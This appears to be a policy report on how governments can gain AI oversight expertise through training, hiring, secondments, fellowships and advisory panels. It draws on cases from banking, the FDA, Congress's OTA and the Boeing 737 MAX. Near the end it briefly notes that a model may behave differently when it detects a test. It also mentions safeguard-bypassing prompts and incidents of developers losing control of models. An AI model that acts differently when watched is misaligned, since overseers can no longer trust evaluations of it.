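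Bank supervision would allow a stronger test. Suppose a supervisor assigned loan files by lottery to examiners with and without specialist experience, and each examiner marked the loans they expected to fail. Researchers could later count the marked loans that failed and those that borrowers repaid, which would give the hit rate and the false alarm rate. They would have to hide the marks from the banks until each loan had failed or been repaid, because a bank that learned of a warning might act to prevent the failure.

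Patent offices could run a similar lottery, but their decisions are harder to judge by outcomes. A court may cancel a patent that an examiner should have refused, but it usually examines only patents that somebody thinks are worth disputing. An inventor whose application the office wrongly rejected may give up. AI regulators would have the same difficulty with systems they blocked, so a trial with them would need test cases with known answers.

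### Pay and turnover

The most common objection to hiring is that governments cannot match what AI companies pay. Published salaries show a wide gap:

| Employer | Published annual pay |
|---|---|
| CMA, lead data engineer | £63,800–£71,550 |
| EU AI Office, posts advertised in 2025 | $55,000–$120,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, below senior leadership | Up to £145,000 |
| Leading AI companies, technical staff | Often $1 million or more |

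The first figure is from the CMA's *Lead Data Engineer* advertisement, the second and fourth are from Transformer, and the third is from The New York Times. EU staff pay very little tax, so the AI Office's salaries are worth more than they look, but still far less than what the companies offer.

Besides pay, slow hiring hinders recruitment in Brussels. Transformer reports that the process takes several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its success shows that a government can recruit specialists if it changes its rules, though at least two of the institute's 2025 recruits came from another public body, the EU's AI Office.

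Hunt found hiring easier than he had expected. Candidates liked the CMA's public mission, and its legal power to demand data gave them access to material they could not see elsewhere. He had more trouble finding people who combined technical skill with management ability and an interest in competition law. He did this hiring before the recent rise in AI salaries, but the New York Times account suggests that mission still matters, since many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages.

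Financial regulators seem to be recruiting few AI specialists. For *Innovation Requires New Skills*, CGAP, which works on access to finance, counted regulators' online job advertisements in Australia, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom between August 2021 and May 2025. The regulators consistently sought people with data and cybersecurity skills but advertised for few AI experts. CGAP could not tell whether regulators filled the posts or advertised some of them more than once. The count is therefore a rough guide to the skills regulators wanted, and it does not show whether pay limited their hiring.

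Specialists who join may not stay. Hunt writes that most of his technologists saw themselves as members of their own profession and did not expect a career in competition policy. The CMA's Digital Markets Unit, which is separate from the data unit, has shrunk by 16% since it gained powers over the largest technology companies, according to *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk* (Menon, 2026). This fall in headcount is not a departure rate, because a unit also shrinks when managers leave vacancies open or move staff elsewhere.

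Political decisions can remove specialists much faster. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, its team of technologists who helped other federal agencies build and buy software. In December the government announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. In April 2026 it hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

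A regulator can limit the damage from losing specialists by having them build tools that their colleagues can use. During the pandemic the CMA received more than 15,000 complaints from consumers in its busiest week. Its data unit wrote software that identified the company and the problem in each complaint, and the CMA used the results to choose which traders to investigate. Colleagues can keep using such software after its author leaves if somebody maintains it, but they lose the author's ability to question an engineer in person. Trained officials leave too, but losing one of 300 is less serious than losing the only person who can test a model.

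### Distance from the decision

A specialist's work can also be wasted if the people who make the decisions never see it or do not understand it. The CMA had a version of this problem early on. Its managers had assumed that data scientists and engineers would want to join case teams, but most preferred to work with data and code. The CMA therefore created the technology insight group, whose members wanted to work on cases and could call on the engineers when necessary. Hunt judges that this kind of expert advice has produced more per person than anything else the unit does.

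The British institute has access to senior politicians but no place in a regulator's case teams. Jade Leung, who was its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Its directors can also write directly to the Prime Minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Ministers are therefore likely to hear of serious findings, but their attention is of limited use to a financial or medical regulator that has to rule on a particular product.

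Moving specialists closer to power also carries a risk. Reuters reports that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters told ABC News that the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Publishing the findings would help outsiders check them, but ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Later that month the centre released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) Guidance on methods is useful to other testers, but it does not show how a particular model performed.

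### What a specialist costs

The choice between hiring and training also depends on cost. The table below compares the cost of one specialist with that of a course for 300 officers. Specialist pay is set at the top of the published British ranges. The other figures are assumptions: officers earn £40,000 a year, pensions, taxes and overheads add 40% to every salary, and a year has 220 working days of 7.4 hours. The course costs cover only the officers' time, not teaching fees.

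| Option | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One-hour course for 300 officers | £10,000 |
| One-day course for 300 officers | £76,000 |
| One CMA lead data engineer for a year | £100,000 |
| One AI Security Institute specialist for a year | £203,000 |
| Five-day course for 300 officers | £382,000 |

An hour of online modules costs much less than any specialist, but a week of teaching costs nearly as much as employing four CMA engineers for a year. If officers needed the week-long course only once every three years, it would cost an average of about £127,000 a year, more than one CMA engineer but less than one of the institute's best-paid specialists.

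Which is better value depends largely on how many cases need an expert. If the 300 officers handled 3,000 files involving AI each year, one engineer could spend only about half an hour on each. If 40 of those files raised hard technical questions, the engineer could spend five and a half days on each, enough time to do some testing. But the officers would have to recognise which 40 to pass on, and the regulator might still need to teach them how.

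## The case for secondments, fellowships and advisory bodies

A regulator that needs an engineer for only 40 files a year could borrow one from a university or company, or share one with other regulators, instead of employing one. Supporters of borrowing argue that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly and that most people who have it work outside government. A specialist who joins a regulator permanently may therefore lose the knowledge that made them worth hiring. Daniel Correa, who heads the Federation of American Scientists, says that AI is changing the assumptions behind policy "faster than policymakers can build their own expertise" (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*).

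Some of this knowledge goes out of date much faster than the rest. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may fail on the next version, but the arithmetic of false alarms stays the same. The case for borrowing experts is therefore strongest for testing the newest models. It is weaker for the basic questions an official should ask any supplier, because a regulator can teach those to its own staff.

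Sharing also lets a regulator pay for only part of a specialist's time. If eleven regulators each needed an AI engineer for 20 days a year, one person working 220 days could serve them all. Each regulator would pay about £9,000 a year if the engineer cost as much as a lead data engineer at the CMA. However, several regulators may need the engineer in the same week.

### Four ways to borrow an expert

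| Arrangement | Where the expert works | How advice reaches a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Inside the agency, on loan from an employer | The secondee works on the file and briefs the official who decides |
| Fellowship | In a legislator's office or an agency, usually for one or two years | The fellow briefs the legislator or official and helps draft bills |
| Standing panel | At their usual job, meeting when needed | The panel sends the agency a formal opinion or warning |
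| Shared pool | In a central hub | A regulator asks the hub for help with a case |

A secondee can read confidential files and talk to the deciding official every day, so the advice needs no special procedure. The US National Science Foundation has long run part of its grant-making this way, with academics on leave from their universities serving as programme officers and recommending which proposals to fund. The main drawback is turnover. If a secondee on a one-year loan spends three months getting a security clearance and learning the procedures, the agency gets nine months of useful work before starting again with someone else.

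Fellowships work similarly, but an outside organisation usually recruits the fellows and often pays them. Three American programmes place technologists with legislators and agencies. TechCongress, a nonprofit, placed 15 fellows in Congress in its latest group, according to its *Where They're Serving*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has funded fellows for 50 years and placed more than 270 across Congress and federal agencies in 2023. The Horizon Institute for Public Service arranges placements of one or two years, mostly for people with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*.

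A fellow can give a legislator technical advice that would otherwise arrive second-hand. In October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI, according to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026). Committee staff usually supply the technical knowledge, in briefings that each member's aides adapt to the member's priorities. Representative Nathaniel Moran does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI bills, so he was recruiting his own fellow.

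The programmes report their success mainly through their fellows' later careers. More than 90% of Horizon's former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress's founder said in 2023 that two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. These figures can both be right because Horizon counts jobs well beyond Congress, but neither shows whether fellows helped legislators write better bills.

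### The EU's scientific panel

Standing panels have more formal ways to inform decisions. In June 2026 the EU appointed 60 experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia, and they serve renewable two-year terms alongside their usual jobs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the process for passing on their advice.

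- **Requested work.** The AI Office can ask for advice, for example on how to evaluate a model. The Commission may then appoint a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two contributors.
- **Alerts.** The panel can warn the Office on its own initiative that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk. A majority of members, so 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, for instance by demanding documents or evaluating the model.
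- **Information requests.** If a rapporteur needs documents from a developer, a third of the members must approve the request. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
- **Help for national authorities.** A national authority can ask for the panel's help with a case, again through the Office.

The AI Office therefore controls nearly every route. It can also delay the start of the two-week period by asking for more information, because the period begins only when a request or alert is complete. If the Office refuses an information request, it must give the panel its reasons, but the regulation does not require reasons when it closes an alert. Experts are paid only for work the Office requested, so a member could spend a month preparing an unrequested alert without pay. These rules protect developers from careless accusations, but they make it harder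 for the panel to raise a risk that the Office has overlooked.

The panel is too new for anyone to judge its effect. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The page reports no alert or decision resulting from the meeting.

### Britain's proposal for a shared hub

Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at British regulators of different sizes for The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*. The staff described gaps in knowledge, poor coordination and trouble attracting and keeping talent. Smaller regulators in particular could hardly build a full team each. The report proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which regulators could join voluntarily. It would train their staff, build shared tools, track how companies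 use AI, and help regulators share people and equipment.

The Turing Institute recommended housing the hub at a politically independent and respected centre of AI expertise. The institute fits that description well, so it had an interest in the recommendation. Its interviews are still useful evidence that regulators wanted to pool expertise, but the interviews could not show that pooling would improve decisions.

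There is no public sign that the government set up the hub. It kept its policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, and in 2024 ministers promised those regulators £10 million to develop their AI capabilities. The same year, four regulators opened a pilot service called the AI and Digital Hub, but it answered companies' questions about regulation and did not lend experts to regulators. A voluntary pool of experts would be hard to fund, because each regulator would like to use it but has little reason to pay for it.

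### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The best record of what an agency does with outside advice comes from medicine, where the FDA can put a difficult question about a drug or device to a committee of outside experts. The committee hears from the company and FDA staff, then usually votes in public. The FDA makes the decision and may ignore the vote.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's final action went against the committee in 22% of them, and in three-quarters of those cases the FDA was stricter than its advisers. It was more likely to disagree when the committee itself was divided, which suggests that officials gave more weight to a clear vote or found the same cases difficult. Daval and colleagues (2023) later found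 that the FDA's decisions on prescription drugs matched 88% of committee votes between 2010 and 2021.

These figures show that the FDA does not always follow its committees, but they don't measure how much the committees influence it. The agency's staff and the committee see much the same evidence, so they would often agree even if officials never read the vote. To measure influence, researchers would have to record before each meeting what officials intended to do, then compare that with what they did afterwards.

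The dispute over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows the effect a public vote can have. In November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether a trial provided good enough evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June anyway, using a faster procedure that accepts indirect evidence of benefit, and three committee members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then restricted payment for the drug largely to patients in clinical trials, and its maker, Biogen, abandoned it in 2024.

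The committee could not stop the approval, but doctors and insurers learned from its vote that independent experts had doubts. The EU's panel may find it harder to alert outsiders in this way. The Commission has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless doing so would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. Much of the evidence about a new AI model is likely to fall under one of those exceptions.

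### What Congress lost in 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technologies. The OTA had its own analysts and an outside advisory council, so its record is evidence for hiring experts as well as borrowing them. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress cut off its funding in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Critics said that its reports arrived too late for the legislative timetable, that some were biased, and that other bodies already did the same work.

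Supporters of the office reply that it gave lawmakers a source of information other than the industry. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) makes this argument. Travis Moore, who later founded TechCongress, had to form a position on a complicated cybersecurity bill when he was a congressional aide. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions and ended up asking a large technology company. He told Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, that this made him "deeply uncomfortable".

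*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, provides better evidence than one aide's memory. They collected records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They used difference-in-differences to study the closure, comparing committees that had relied heavily on information produced inside Congress with those that had relied on it less. After 1995, the heavily reliant committees invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses.

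This is surprising, because one might expect a committee that lost its in-house experts to call in more outsiders. Ban and colleagues argue that committees need internal resources to choose and arrange expert witnesses. If they are right, borrowed experts are a poor substitute for permanent staff, since an organisation needs some knowledge of its own to choose them.

The study may not isolate the effect of losing the OTA, because the new House majority also cut Congress's other internal resources in 1995, and the committees that depended most on the OTA may have suffered most from those cuts too. It also measures only who testified, and a committee could hear fewer scientists without passing worse laws.

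Congress has since rebuilt some of what it lost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then created a dedicated science and technology team, which grew to more than 100 people in two years but still had to work within the GAO's cautious culture, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress*.

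More reports may not solve the problem, however. In 2006 Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said that Congress had plenty of information but lacked the ability to judge whether it was valid and useful (American Institute of Physics, 2006). His complaint supports both having an adviser close at hand and training the legislators' own staff.

In October 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to revive the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that the OTA was slow. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. These short placements would suit quick questions better than long assessments, which staff might leave before finishing. Will reports that the bill does not specify any funding.

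### Why judges seldom appoint their own experts

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets American federal judges appoint their own expert witness for a single case, so they need not depend on experts the two sides have chosen and paid. A judge who would otherwise have to rule on an AI system's output without expert testimony could use this power.

Few judges have appointed their own experts. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, and found that only about a fifth had ever done so, most of them once. The survey is old, but the reasons the judges gave still apply. They thought few cases needed such an expert, and they were reluctant to interfere with a system in which each side presents its own evidence. Some had trouble finding a neutral expert or deciding who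 should pay. Judges also tended to notice the need shortly before trial, too late to find anyone.

When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's view. The experts may have been right, but choosing the expert could come close to deciding the case, so judges have some reason to be careful about appointing one.

Appointing an expert panel works best when many cases can use its findings. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of claims over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review whether the implants caused disease. About two years later, they reported that the evidence did not support a link. A court could reasonably wait that long for an answer affecting thousands of people, but not for advice on one AI-generated video at a sentencing. If many courts faced disputes over the same AI system, a shared panel might be worth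 the delay.

### Whose interests borrowed experts serve

An expert on loan from a company may favour it, and so may an official who hopes to work there later. This movement between regulators and industry is known as the revolving door. Critics fear that it leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Research on permanent officials who later left supports both sides. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied US patent examiners, some of whom left to join law firms. Those who left had granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and had also been more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was stronger when firms were hiring, which is fairly strong evidence of bias, because a preference for colleagues the examiners already knew would not vary with a firm's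 vacancies. The patents granted through this leniency seemed to be of lower quality, as later patents cited them less.

The result was different in securities regulation. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Overall, the lawyers who later joined private firms had been tougher in enforcement, which suggests they were demonstrating their skill to future employers. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of the opposite.

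The difference may come from what employers can see. A lawyer who wins a public case against a company shows their skill to every firm that might hire them. A patent examiner who rightly refuses an application gets little notice, but the firm that applied will remember an examiner who did it a favour. AI oversight involves both kinds of decision. A large fine would build a specialist's reputation, but hardly anyone outside the regulator would learn that a tester had decided to run one more evaluation.

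Secondees from industry pose a greater risk than either group because they know which company they will return to. A regulator can reduce the risk by borrowing staff from universities instead, or by keeping industry secondees off cases involving their employers and close competitors. In a field with only a few leading developers, that restriction might leave them with little work.

The EU bars members of its scientific panel from any job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, and publishes their declarations of interest. But the ban applies only during their term, so a member could join a developer soon afterwards. The US Federal Reserve has been less strict. In August 2026, Democratic lawmakers complained that three members of its AI task force had "direct financial ties to the AI industry" and asked the Federal Reserve to add people who could speak for workers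 (Bracken, 2026, *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force*).

### The dispute over privately funded fellows

In Washington, the argument about independence has centred on who pays the fellows. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico article by Brendan Bordelon, reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It supported them through Horizon, which it had effectively created in 2022. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million.

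Some critics saw a financial conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said that fellows should not work on subjects where their funders had specific policy interests. Another critic, the AI researcher Deborah Raji, feared that attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other present harms.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the funders and said the organisation had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not select applicants for their views on long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote there that it valued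 ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to share a worldview.

The two sides also disagreed about who would gain from requiring a licence to develop advanced AI, one of the main policies under discussion. Raji argued that only a few large companies could meet the requirements, so licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden those same companies and exempt smaller firms with less dangerous models. Both effects are possible, because a firm content to build small models would benefit from the exemption, while one trying to catch up with the leaders would face a new barrier. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, which makes it harder to argue that the fellows were there to advance the company's wishes.

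Raji's concern about priorities is harder to answer, because a funder can influence Congress without choosing any fellows. If it pays for experts on AI and biosecurity, legislators will hear more about those subjects than about ones that nobody funds. Horizon has since drawn on other large donors. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, of which $11.8 million (39%) came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

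AI companies have also paid for fellows more directly. Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money for six new AAAS fellows, who worked on AI in Senate offices. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, proposed the programme and helped raise the money. The AAAS replied that the companies could not influence which fellows it chose or where they worked. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and that lawmakers who want good policy should talk to people who build the technology.

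Several Senate offices said that their senators made the decisions and that fellows worked under supervision. These arrangements offer some protection, but a senior aide who cannot assess a technical claim may not notice when a fellow's advice is one-sided. The evidence in both articles mostly concerns money and access, and no study has compared bills from offices with and without privately funded fellows.

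TechCongress has reduced the conflict by refusing corporate money, although a co-founder of LinkedIn paid for its start. It also avoids applicants who want to work on only one technology. Moore argues that its fellows can tell when a company's technical claims are wrong, which helps Congress resist lobbyists. Congress could reduce the conflict further by paying for the experts itself. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that the senator wanted more money for offices to recruit and keep their own experts, and Zwetsloot said he hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

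## The case that knowledge is not what limits oversight

Training, hiring and borrowing experts all add knowledge. The fourth view is that governments should first deal with other obstacles, because a good oversight decision has four requirements:

1. The official knows enough to understand the evidence.
2. The official has information about the particular system.
3. The law gives the official the power to act.
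4. The official has a reason to act, such as a superior who will support an unpopular decision.

Improving one of these achieves little while another is missing. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 dangerous AI systems come before a regulator. Its officials know enough to recognise the danger in 60% of cases, have the documents that would reveal it in 50%, have the power to block the system in 80%, and have enough reason to use that power in 50%. If the four are independent, officials block 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 12 systems. A course that raised recognition to 90% would raise the total to 18. A law that gave officials the documents every time would raise it to 24 without the course, and the two together would raise it to 36.

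Training therefore has some value even if this argument is right, and its value grows as governments remove the other obstacles. The course alone leads officials to block six more systems, but it leads them to block twelve more once they have the documents. Older fields are the easiest place to judge how much the other obstacles matter in practice, because researchers and official inquiries there have been able to tell them apart.

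### Two examiners for the same bank

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, with 12 or 18 months between inspections. The federal examiner comes from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Both examiners rate the bank on the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious trouble. Because the rotation is fixed, neither examiner should systematically get the weaker banks.

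*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly undid the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

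The rotation holds the bank and the rules constant, but not the examiners' skill. To find out why state examiners were more lenient, Agarwal and colleagues looked at which factors widened the gap. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each factor.

| Change | State examiners' extra leniency |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% |
| Fewer examiners moving on to jobs in finance | About 25% |
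| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% |
| Smaller share of the budget spent on training | About 10% |

A rise in local unemployment does not make examiners less able to read a bank's accounts. The first row is therefore good evidence that motives matter, and that state examiners were reluctant to be hard on local lenders in a slump. It is not conclusive, because loans may also be harder to judge in a slump, which would give more skilled examiners an advantage.

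Knowledge has a smaller role in the other rows. Agarwal and colleagues treat moves into finance as a sign of able examiners, and they found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of a job. States with more experienced examiners also gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The result for training is a correlation, and states that spend more on it may differ in other ways. Still, a state can change its training budget much more easily than its unemployment rate.

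States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners had. Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, but these patterns suggest that the state examiners were missing or excusing real problems. Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading the patterns as proof of causation.

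### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. The official inquiries describe what the FAA's engineers did not understand, what Boeing did not tell them, and where managers overruled them.

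The FAA understood too little about MCAS. According to Insurance Journal (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from several countries found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design, and those specialists had "inadequate awareness" of the software. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA therefore could not properly assess the certification work Boeing proposed. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

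However, the people who lacked this understanding included aviation specialists. They needed facts about one piece of software, which no general course would have taught them, and Boeing had kept some of the most important facts to itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives two examples:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents, but committee staff found no evidence that it told the FAA. No rule required it to.
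- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

At least four of the people who knew about the simulator test were Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model.

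In other cases the FAA's engineers had the knowledge and the information, but managers overruled them. Specialists warned that fragments from a failing engine could damage the 737 MAX's rudder cable. Managers accepted the design against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts. The cable played no part in either of the plane's two crashes, so the crashes do not show who was right.

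Boeing's 787 is a better test of whether knowledge limits oversight. According to a former FAA engineer, a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's own certification staff, who rejected the idea. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container. More training for the engineer would not have changed the decision, because the engineer had already proposed the fix that the FAA later required.

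The FAA also had a warning between the two 737 MAX crashes. In a December 2018 risk assessment, it estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate covered many years of flying, so it did not predict another crash within months. The FAA's head of aviation safety later told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

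The rules themselves were also an obstacle. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, points out in its report *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe if its systems interact in unforeseen ways. A draft FAA review written after the first crash found no breach of the rules in the certification of MCAS.

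Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its conclusion that the FAA was subject to regulatory capture is partly a political judgment. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, raised a similar concern. Its staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was recertifying the aircraft. By then the FAA knew how dangerous MCAS could be, so ignorance of the software cannot explain why it allowed this.

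### Why officials leave evidence unused

In aviation, the company often had the missing information. Research on Pakistani civil servants deals with a different problem, which is that officials do not use evidence that is available. In an article on Almendron, Michael Callen, Adnan Khan and colleagues describe their survey of 1,509 civil servants in Pakistan and 108 in India. Few of the officials reported trouble getting data or studies. They said they had to decide too quickly to consult evidence, their departments could not analyse it, and nobody rewarded them for using it.

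Officials also told the researchers that their organisations centralised decisions and discouraged new ideas. One in Lahore said, "The people at the top are not interested in evidence." A course for officials at that person's grade would do little to change this. But these are the officials' own explanations, and people may prefer to blame their superiors.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which they gave Pakistani officials either statistics or a single person's story in support of a policy. Statistics changed officials' minds more on average. Support for four of the 12 policies fell after officials saw favourable statistics, but these drops could be due to chance. Positive stories about appointing specialists instead of generalists to senior posts made officials less favourable to the idea. Many of them may have been generalists who wanted those posts themselves.

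Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In *Policy Decisions and Evidence Use among Civil Servants*, another experiment in Pakistan, officials worked on a task alone and then in small groups. The groups did not do significantly better than individuals, although they could have if they had made better use of their members' existing knowledge. If an agency trains one member of each team, the rest of the team may never benefit.

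Giving the right person a simple piece of information can achieve much more. *Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) studied an app that collected data on Pakistani health clinics. When the app flagged a clinic to supervisors as performing poorly, doctors' attendance there rose by 75%. The supervisors already had authority over the clinics and needed no training to understand that a doctor was absent. This result is difficult to repeat in AI oversight because nobody can yet reduce the safety of an AI model to anything so simple.

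*Personalities and public sector performance* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing better people and giving them better incentives each make the other more effective. The study measured health workers' personalities, not their technical knowledge. But the finding fits the idea that the four requirements multiply one another's effects, and it suggests that agencies should not treat skill and incentives as alternatives.

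### What AI regulators may demand

Regulators' legal power to obtain information about AI varies widely. The European Commission has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models, except some open-source ones, to document how they trained and tested each model and to hand over the documents on request. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

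If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself. It can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts. A developer that supplies misleading information risks a fine. Such powers help only if officials use them, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA had not fully exercised its authority over Boeing.

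American states have given their officials much less power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But the Act does not give officials a right to test a model, and developers may leave trade secrets out of what they publish.

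New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's main duties are due to begin in January 2027.

These laws leave gaps that training cannot fill, including one for models that developers use only inside the company. The preamble to the EU AI Act says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. California's law covers internal use, but developers send the state only summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. An expert reading a summary may suspect that a test was badly designed, but cannot check without seeing the test.

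Some of the information regulators need does not exist. Developers cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and their tests cover only a tiny share of the requests people might make. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. An official with a doctorate in machine learning and access to every document would still have to decide under uncertainty. Training regulators would not reduce that uncertainty, though better research might.

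### Knowing what to ask for

Supporters of training can reasonably reply that officials who don't understand a technology don't know what information to request, and legislators who don't understand it don't know what powers to grant. On this view, knowledge helps officials obtain the other three requirements, so the invented example was wrong to treat the four as independent. For example, the Commission has to specify what information it wants when it makes a formal request under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, so somebody must know which records a developer is likely to keep.

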